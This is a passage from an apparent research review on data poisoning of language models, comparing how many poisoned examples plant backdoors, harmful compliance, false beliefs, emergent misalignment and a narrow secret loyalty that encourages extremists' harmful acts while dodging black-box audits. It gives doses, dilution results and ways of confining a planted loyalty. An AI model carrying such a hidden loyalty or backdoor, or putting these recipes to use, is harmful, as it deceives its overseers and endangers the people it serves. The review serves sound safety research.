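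Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment without any harmful questions in the training data, attaching the trigger to harmless ones instead. The models needed about 150 poisoned examples, three times as many as before, to agree to harmful requests reliably. The smaller Llama model gave a harmful answer to roughly 20% of the requests with the trigger and 5% without it. The models were still learning the same word, so they presumably needed the extra examples to generalise from harmless questions to harmful ones. An attacker may therefore need more poisoned examples if they have to look harmless, even for a one-word payload.

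*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) varied complexity more directly, using the same fine-tuning method to plant two behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first was a simple backdoor, in which the model answers one fixed sentence with another. The second was a narrow secret loyalty to a particular politician. When a user holds extreme views and is considering a harmful act that would help the politician, the model encourages the act. With everyone else, it should behave like a normal assistant.

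The simple backdoor appeared abruptly, between 640 and 832 training samples, and worked every time by 896. The loyalty appeared in 69.5% of test conversations after training on a file of about 60,000 samples, roughly 67 times as many as 896. Lamerton and Roger attribute this gap to the complexity of the payload. It is the clearest sign in these studies that a more sophisticated behaviour needs more poison, but the factor of 67 doesn't measure how much more.

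No series of smaller training files was reported for the planted loyalty, so 60,000 samples worked but may not be the minimum. The triggers also differ. A model can recognise a fixed sentence by its words, but it has to infer from a conversation whether someone holds extreme views.

The two figures also reflect different standards of precision. Much of the loyalty's training file consists of examples in which the model refuses, either because the user isn't an extremist or because the act would help some other politician. When the researchers left these out, the loyalty appeared slightly more often in conversations that met the condition (77.0%), but also in about a fifth of those that didn't, compared with 1.5% for the full loyalty. The simple backdoor first reached 100% at around 1,024 samples, when the model also produced the payload for 21% of inputs without the trigger. That rate had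 fallen to 1% by 16,000 samples. If both behaviours have to be about that precise, the figures to compare are 16,000 and 60,000, which differ by less than a factor of four.

The researchers also diluted the poisoned data for the loyalty to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data, while keeping the number of poisoned samples the model saw at about 48,000. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of test conversations, respectively.

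These success rates apply to a rather narrow behaviour. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition led the conversation, the original 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in only 10 of 20 attempts. An attacker who wanted the loyalty to appear in a wider range of conversations would probably need more varied examples, and perhaps more of them.

### The amounts side by side

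| Planted behaviour | Study | Training stage | Parameters | Smallest amount tested | Success | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | 100 documents | Failed; 250 documents worked | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
| Gibberish | Zhang | Pretraining, then post-training | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.0001% of tokens | No clear success; 0.001% worked | Replies with perplexity above 100 |
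| Repeating the prompt | Zhang | Pretraining, then post-training | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of tokens | Worked, better in larger models | Share of the prompt repeated |
| Complying with harmful requests | Zhang | Pretraining, then post-training | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of tokens | No measurable effect | Unsafe replies |
| 100 product and factual preferences | Zhang | Pretraining, then post-training | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of tokens | Consistent shift | Which of two answers is more probable |
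| Fixed command, rare string | Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then post-training | 4 billion | 2,500 documents | 1.4%; 10.5% with about 500,000 | Pass@32 |
| Fixed command, ordinary string | Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then post-training | 4 billion | 250 documents | 0.0%; 92.7% with about 500,000 | Pass@32 |
| Three agent actions | Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 6 billion | 20% of examples | 35.0% to 100%, by task and method | Attack success rate |
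| One word of agreement | Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1 and 8 billion | 5 examples | Near 100% only from about 50 | Replies that open with the word |
| Harmful answer after agreeing | Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1 and 8 billion | 5 examples | 60% to 80% from about 50 | Unsafe replies |
| One fixed sentence | Lamerton and Roger | Fine-tuning | 7 billion | Under 640 samples | 100% by 896 samples | Replies containing the sentence |
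| Narrow secret loyalty | Lamerton and Roger | Fine-tuning | 7 billion | About 48,000 poisoned samples | 55.5% to 64.5% | Conversations showing the loyalty |

A curve drawn through these rows in order of amount, with a word of agreement near one end and the loyalty near the other, would mean very little. One reason is that the same behaviour can need very different amounts at different stages of training. An attempt to make models comply with harmful requests failed with 100 million tokens of poison in pretraining, yet 100 poisoned examples were enough in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. Their model could already write such answers, and they tested it without further training. The pretrained models had to learn the behaviour from scratch and keep it through safety training aimed at removing that kind of answer.

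Some backdoors planted by fine-tuning do last. When Wang and colleagues trained two of their poisoned agents further on clean data, the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time. But those agents had learned from heavily poisoned datasets, and the other fine-tuned models in the table had no clean training afterwards. A backdoor that takes 50 examples to plant might take many more if it has to survive further training on clean data.

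Results also vary so much within a single study that only a large effect of complexity would stand out in this table. In the 4-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained, the same command at the same dose scored anywhere from 92.7% to almost zero, depending on the trigger, the form of the poison and whether they counted one attempt or 32. The payload was equally complex in every case. The form of the poison might also partly explain why Zhang's group failed with harmful requests. The group wrote its poison as example conversations, the form that did so badly for Hu's command, and prose might have worked better.

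The metrics range from very demanding to very lenient, and behaviours with a lenient test will look easier to plant, whatever their complexity. To count as running the command, an agent has to produce the attacker's full address and pass the result to the right program. To count as having a preference, a model only has to assign one sentence a higher probability than another, and it might never express that preference unprompted.

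The most serious distortion may come from which attacks researchers test at low doses. Zhang's group went down to a thousandth of its main dose for gibberish, because gibberish worked best, but never lowered the dose for its other objectives. We therefore know that 0.1% worked for repeated prompts and preferences, but not how much less would have been enough. If researchers look for the minimum mainly in their easiest attacks, simple behaviours will seem to need far less poison than complicated ones, even if the true amounts are similar. If repeated prompts also worked at 0.001%, a hundredfold difference between two rows of the table would disappear.

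## How a model's existing knowledge changes the amount needed

Tan and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned examples to make two Llama models write long harmful answers, because the models could already write such answers and the poison only had to trigger them. If other behaviours work the same way, the amount of poison needed depends mostly on how much of the behaviour a model already has, and even a very elaborate behaviour could take few examples to plant.

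### The argument from existing knowledge

The fullest case for this comes from the commenter who disputed that a secret loyalty needs far more data than a simple backdoor. They rely on simulator theory, which holds that a base model learns to imitate the many kinds of people who wrote its training text. They therefore expect that a base model already knows how to play someone with a hidden agenda and that this ability survives post-training, so "only a fairly small amount of training data" would connect it to a cue. In the Bayesian calculation, a familiar character starts with good prior odds, so a little evidence is enough to bring it out.

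The commenter makes this prediction only for principals that are at least moderately well known. A model would know nothing about an invented trade union, so the model's actions might be less predictable without extra training. This limit makes the argument easier to test. If the argument is right, a familiar target should take less data than an unfamiliar one, and a small, narrow dataset should be able to change much more of the model's behavior than it demonstrates.

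### Narrow data with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow data having broad effects. Jan Betley and others discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless data. The insecure code contained no examples of harmful conversation, so the model must have connected the code with something more general it had already learned, perhaps a careless or malicious character.

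The datasets can be fairly small. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* used 1,247 examples of harmful medical advice, 1,156 of harmful financial advice and 1,089 about sport. The medical data produced the 22.8% misalignment rate mentioned earlier. That rate is based on 400 answers, 50 to each of eight questions, so it is evidence of a broad change but not a very thorough test.

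Even these sizes may be well above the minimum, because some examples cause much more misalignment than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% subset of the bad data produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified parameters associated with one narrow kind of misalignment, removed them, and then fine-tuned the model on another kind. Removing these parameters often reduced the broad misalignment that followed, while removing random parameters did not. Different kinds of bad data therefore seem to rely partly on the same parameters, as one would expect if each dataset brings out something the model already has. Broad misalignment is also more than a loss of refusals, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025)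 found it even in "helpful-only" models, which developers train to help without teaching them to refuse.

Weird generalisation is a similar effect with training data that looks harmless. In the Hitler experiment by Owain Evans's team, the biographical details never named him, so the model had to infer whom they described and supply his opinions from its existing knowledge. The same research introduced inductive backdoors, which Lamerton and Roger describe as emerging when a model generalises from individually benign training examples. The bird-name experiment by Clarke and colleagues used 600 outdated names, which taught the model very little about the nineteenth century but could still make it write in the style of the period.

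In subliminal learning, the training data has no visible connection to the trait it passes on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example of a "student" model that was trained on numbers from a cat-obsessed "teacher" model and then made a cat pun when asked for its favourite animal. The student can't have learned the pun from the numbers, so the training must have drawn on what the model already knew.

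Subliminal learning is less dependable than the other effects. Researchers found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and have also shown it in a few small open models, but the student generally had to share the teacher's base model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If so, it may have little relevance to poisoned pretraining data, because pretraining adjusts every parameter.

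### False facts and how plausible they are

Facts are easier to use than characters for testing whether familiarity reduces the amount of data needed, because researchers can measure how plausible a model finds a statement before they train it. Synthetic document fine-tuning is a method for making a model treat a false statement as true. A language model writes thousands of documents that take the statement for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built on a version that Rowan Wang and others had published in April of that year. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum's group implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

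The researchers say a model believes a fact if it acts on the fact as well as repeating it. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model directly about baking, and also had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

The experiments used 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible falsehoods, such as a claim about a golfer's career, was quite firm under direct questioning. Belief in absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, continued to strengthen with more documents.

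The probability the model assigned to a false fact before training was a good predictor of how well the training would implant it. The researchers measured this probability with multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 facts, it accounted for almost 60% of the variation in the strength of the implanted belief on most tests (*r*² of nearly 0.6). Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well. The result is encouraging for ranking behaviours by how often an unpoisoned model produces them, although it concerns success after a fixed amount of training, not the number of documents needed.

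Implausible facts also needed more varied documents. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but repeated a smaller set of documents more often, the model still believed the more plausible facts. For one of the absurd facts, cutting the set from 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%. Another test kept 40,000 documents but varied how many different instructions were used to produce them. This hardly affected answers to direct questions, but more variety made the model much better at applying the false fact to indirectly related problems. An attacker who wants a behaviour to carry over to new situations may therefore need more varied poisoned data, even if repetitive data is enough to pass a simple test.

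These experiments support the argument that plausibility matters, but they also show a weakness in the commenter's reasoning from prompts. A prompt was enough to make Llama act on most of the false facts, yet training the same beliefs into the model took thousands of documents.

The extra data made the false belief more resistant to argument. When a second model argued against the false fact for four turns, prompted models often gave it up, while trained ones usually defended it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept the facts listed in their prompts. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the resulting beliefs were still less resistant to argument than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

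### Model size with the data held fixed

Larger models generally know more, so they should need less poison if existing knowledge reduces the amount needed. To test this, researchers have to give every model the same data, which Souly and colleagues didn't do in their main experiment.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models on the same datasets. The models came from eight families and had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each training set contained 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned, and each model went through its training set five times. One kind of poison answered harmful requests, another criticised Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality, and a third planted a backdoor that made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a later year.

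Larger models learned significantly more from the harmful answers (*p* = 0.001) and from the political commentary (*p* = 0.022). The code backdoor showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.129). Fitting the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, against the logarithm of the number of parameters gave a slope of 0.063. If that is the natural logarithm, a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.15 higher, which is noticeable but not overwhelming.

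In Google's Gemma 2 family, the trend was reversed, and larger versions learned less from the poison. Without Gemma 2, the tendency of larger models to learn more is significant for all three kinds of poison by the end of training, but it is hard to justify leaving out the one family that contradicts the result. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the way Google trained Gemma 2 might explain the exception, or that its smallest version might be unusually easy to poison.

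Other fine-tuning studies have also mostly found that larger models are at least as susceptible as smaller ones. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify more than twice as many texts as a 770-million-parameter one. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model in that study was less susceptible to a different attack, which made models print random text or repeat a phrase. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. When Draganov and colleagues tried to make three sizes of Gemma 3 admire each of 30 public figures, the largest model shifted towards the most figures. Figures that a model already favoured also tended to gain more, though this tendency was weak.

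Model size made no difference to the narrow secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. With the same training file, the loyalty appeared in 70.0% of test conversations for both a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one, almost exactly the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model. The file held around 60,000 conversations, which may have been more than any of the three models needed. The largest model, which should know much more about politics, might still have learned the loyalty from far fewer, so the similar rates don't necessarily count against the argument.

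When larger models learn more from the same poison, as they did in the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the cause may be something other than existing knowledge. Larger models tend to learn more from any example. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that safety training might be easier to remove from larger models, and propose checking whether the trend is stronger for harmful behaviours than for benign ones. A more direct test of the role of knowledge would compare two models of the same size, only one of which had been trained on text about the intended target.

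The effect is clearer when a model completely lacks an ability the attack needs. Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier attack that first taught a model a cipher, then trained it on harmful examples written in that cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher and consistently produced harmful answers, but GPT-3.5 failed to learn it, so the second step could not work.

### Broad changes are often inconsistent

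The main objection to the argument from existing knowledge is that changing a model broadly is much easier than changing it reliably. Even with the trigger present, the model trained on harmful medical advice gave acceptable or incoherent answers more than three-quarters of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares fine-tuned models that have the same misalignment rate on a standard set of questions but misbehave in different ways. An attacker who wants a particular kind of misbehaviour therefore can't rely on getting it.

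Measured rates of misalignment also depend on which model judges the answers and where researchers set the threshold. Some answers that look misaligned may just be mistakes, because training on bad data can make a model less competent. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) therefore varies the share of incorrect data and studies domain performance and emergent misalignment as separate outcomes.

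Political opinions and factual beliefs are inconsistent in similar ways. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their opinions less on questions less closely related to the training data, although the shift still affected a practical task that tested for gender bias. The Llama model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post about these methods, argues that language models don't have clear-cut beliefs, only a collection of tendencies that resemble them. If that is right, there may be no single number of documents at which a model starts to believe something.

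A change to one of a model's beliefs can also spread too far. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares two models trained on synthetic documents. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the false belief spread to related beliefs as intended, but also changed unrelated ones. The 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept its unrelated beliefs, but the false belief didn't always spread to the related ones. Two models are too few to establish a general trade-off between changing related beliefs and preserving unrelated ones.

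### How much of the data was poison

Many of the most dramatic results come from datasets that were wholly or largely poison. Neither Betley's insecure code nor the harmful medical data behind the 22.8% rate had any good data mixed in. In the main experiments by Slocum and colleagues, half of the documents were about the false fact. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that broad misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect data. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data largely confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the bad data. A few hundred bad examples scattered through a large corpus might therefore have no broad effect.

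The table shows other results that do come from small shares of poisoned data, along with the sizes of the training sets. The results use different measures, so the success rates in different rows aren't directly comparable.

| What the researchers tried to produce | Poisoned data | Share of training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment after a trigger, from medical advice | 1,247 examples | 100% | 22.8% of answers |
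| Belief in a false fact | 40,000 documents | 50% | Strong, except for the least plausible facts |
| Answers in German after a trigger, by subliminal learning | 5,000 examples | 5% | 72.0% of answers |
| Nineteenth-century style after a trigger, from bird names | 600 examples | 3% | 71.9% of answers |
| Narrow secret loyalty, most diluted version | About 48,000 samples | 3% | 55.5% of conversations |
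| Hostility towards Joe Biden | Up to 100 examples | Up to 2% | Nearly the maximum in GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| Vulnerable code when the prompt gives a later year | Up to 100 examples | Up to 2% | Most GPT models did not learn it |

Most of the behaviours that worked at small shares had a trigger or a narrow subject that the clean data didn't contradict. For instance, the clean data used with the political poison consisted of extracts from books, which would rarely if ever have mentioned Biden. These results fit the earlier explanation for when the share of poison matters. They also suggest that existing knowledge can make a small amount of poison enough to plant a behaviour in a narrow context, but not everywhere.

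The last two rows are the most informative comparison, because Bowen and colleagues used the same models and doses for both. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned strong hostility towards Biden, presumably because they already knew how a partisan commentator talks. They could surely write vulnerable code too, but of the GPT models tested, only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor to any real extent, and only at the highest dose, so knowledge can't explain the difference. The difficulty seems to have been in learning when to write vulnerable code. The clean data for the backdoor was safe code for similar requests, so the model had to learn that a different year in the prompt should reverse its behaviour.

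### What a secret loyalty would add

According to the secret-loyalty post, how much more data a loyalty needs is an open question, and the difficulty lies in the model's goals rather than its knowledge. A secretly loyal model has to judge in which conversations to act and in which to hold back, which a model doesn't need to do to play Hitler on cue.

Existing knowledge can make it harder to teach a model to limit a behaviour to its intended target, as Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows. When they left out the refusals, the loyalty spread to other politicians, mainly those with similar politics to the intended one, as if the model had learned a loyalty to that kind of politician. The model's knowledge of politics helped the behaviour spread, and the attacker needed extra data to confine it. This partly supports Banerjee and Aarne's doubt that a method as indirect as poisoning pretraining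 data could instil a precise loyalty.

Even simple false facts are hard to conceal in a model. When Slocum and colleagues trained models only on documents about a false fact, the models brought up its subject in barely related conversations. Adding ordinary web text and adjusting the training reduced this but didn't eliminate it. The researchers could also often find the implanted fact by asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs. An attacker who wants to give a model a secret loyalty would have to prevent the same kind of leak.

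The planted behaviour might not last either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on 200 benign examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. It may take little data to bring out an existing character and even less to restore the usual assistant. This could overstate how easily the misalignment is removed, because it might remain on prompts that resemble the poison. Still, no one has shown that a character brought out by a small dataset would survive a commercial model's full post-training.

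An attacker may also find it harder to get these effects from ordinary writing. According to the same paper, data written by people produced broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Most of the strong results come from synthetic data that researchers designed to be consistently bad.

### Where the two views make different predictions

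A model's existing knowledge better explains why training on insecure code affects conversations about other subjects, why a few biographical details can bring out Hitler's opinions, and why plausible falsehoods need fewer documents than absurd ones. None of these results fits the view that the amount of poison needed depends on how complicated the finished behaviour looks. But that view better explains why Bowen's models learned a political bias more readily than a conditional backdoor, and why Lamerton and Roger needed so many refusals in their training data.

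The two views are largely compatible. It may take little poisoned data to give a model a new character and much more to control when that character appears. In that case, a loyal model's plans could become more elaborate as models improve, without more poisoned data, but the attacker would still have to teach the model each additional condition on the loyalty. The views still differ on how much data a broad secret loyalty would need in total, which no experiment has measured.

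One useful experiment would plant the same loyalty twice, once to a famous organisation and once to an invented one, using documents that differ only in the name. If existing knowledge matters most, loyalty to the famous organisation should need far fewer examples. If most of the data goes into teaching the model when to act and when to hold back, both loyalties should need a similar number, because the model has to learn this in either case.

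Researchers could also repeat Lamerton and Roger's experiment with much smaller training files. The commenter's view implies that a crude loyalty should appear after a few hundred examples, even if it misfires often, and that the rest of the 60,000 mainly make it more selective. If even a crude loyalty took tens of thousands of examples, existing knowledge would reduce the amount needed by much less than the commenter thinks. If a few hundred conversations about policy also made the model favour its principal when it wrote code, and the loyalty survived ordinary post-training, it would be hard to argue that a general loyalty needs far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor.
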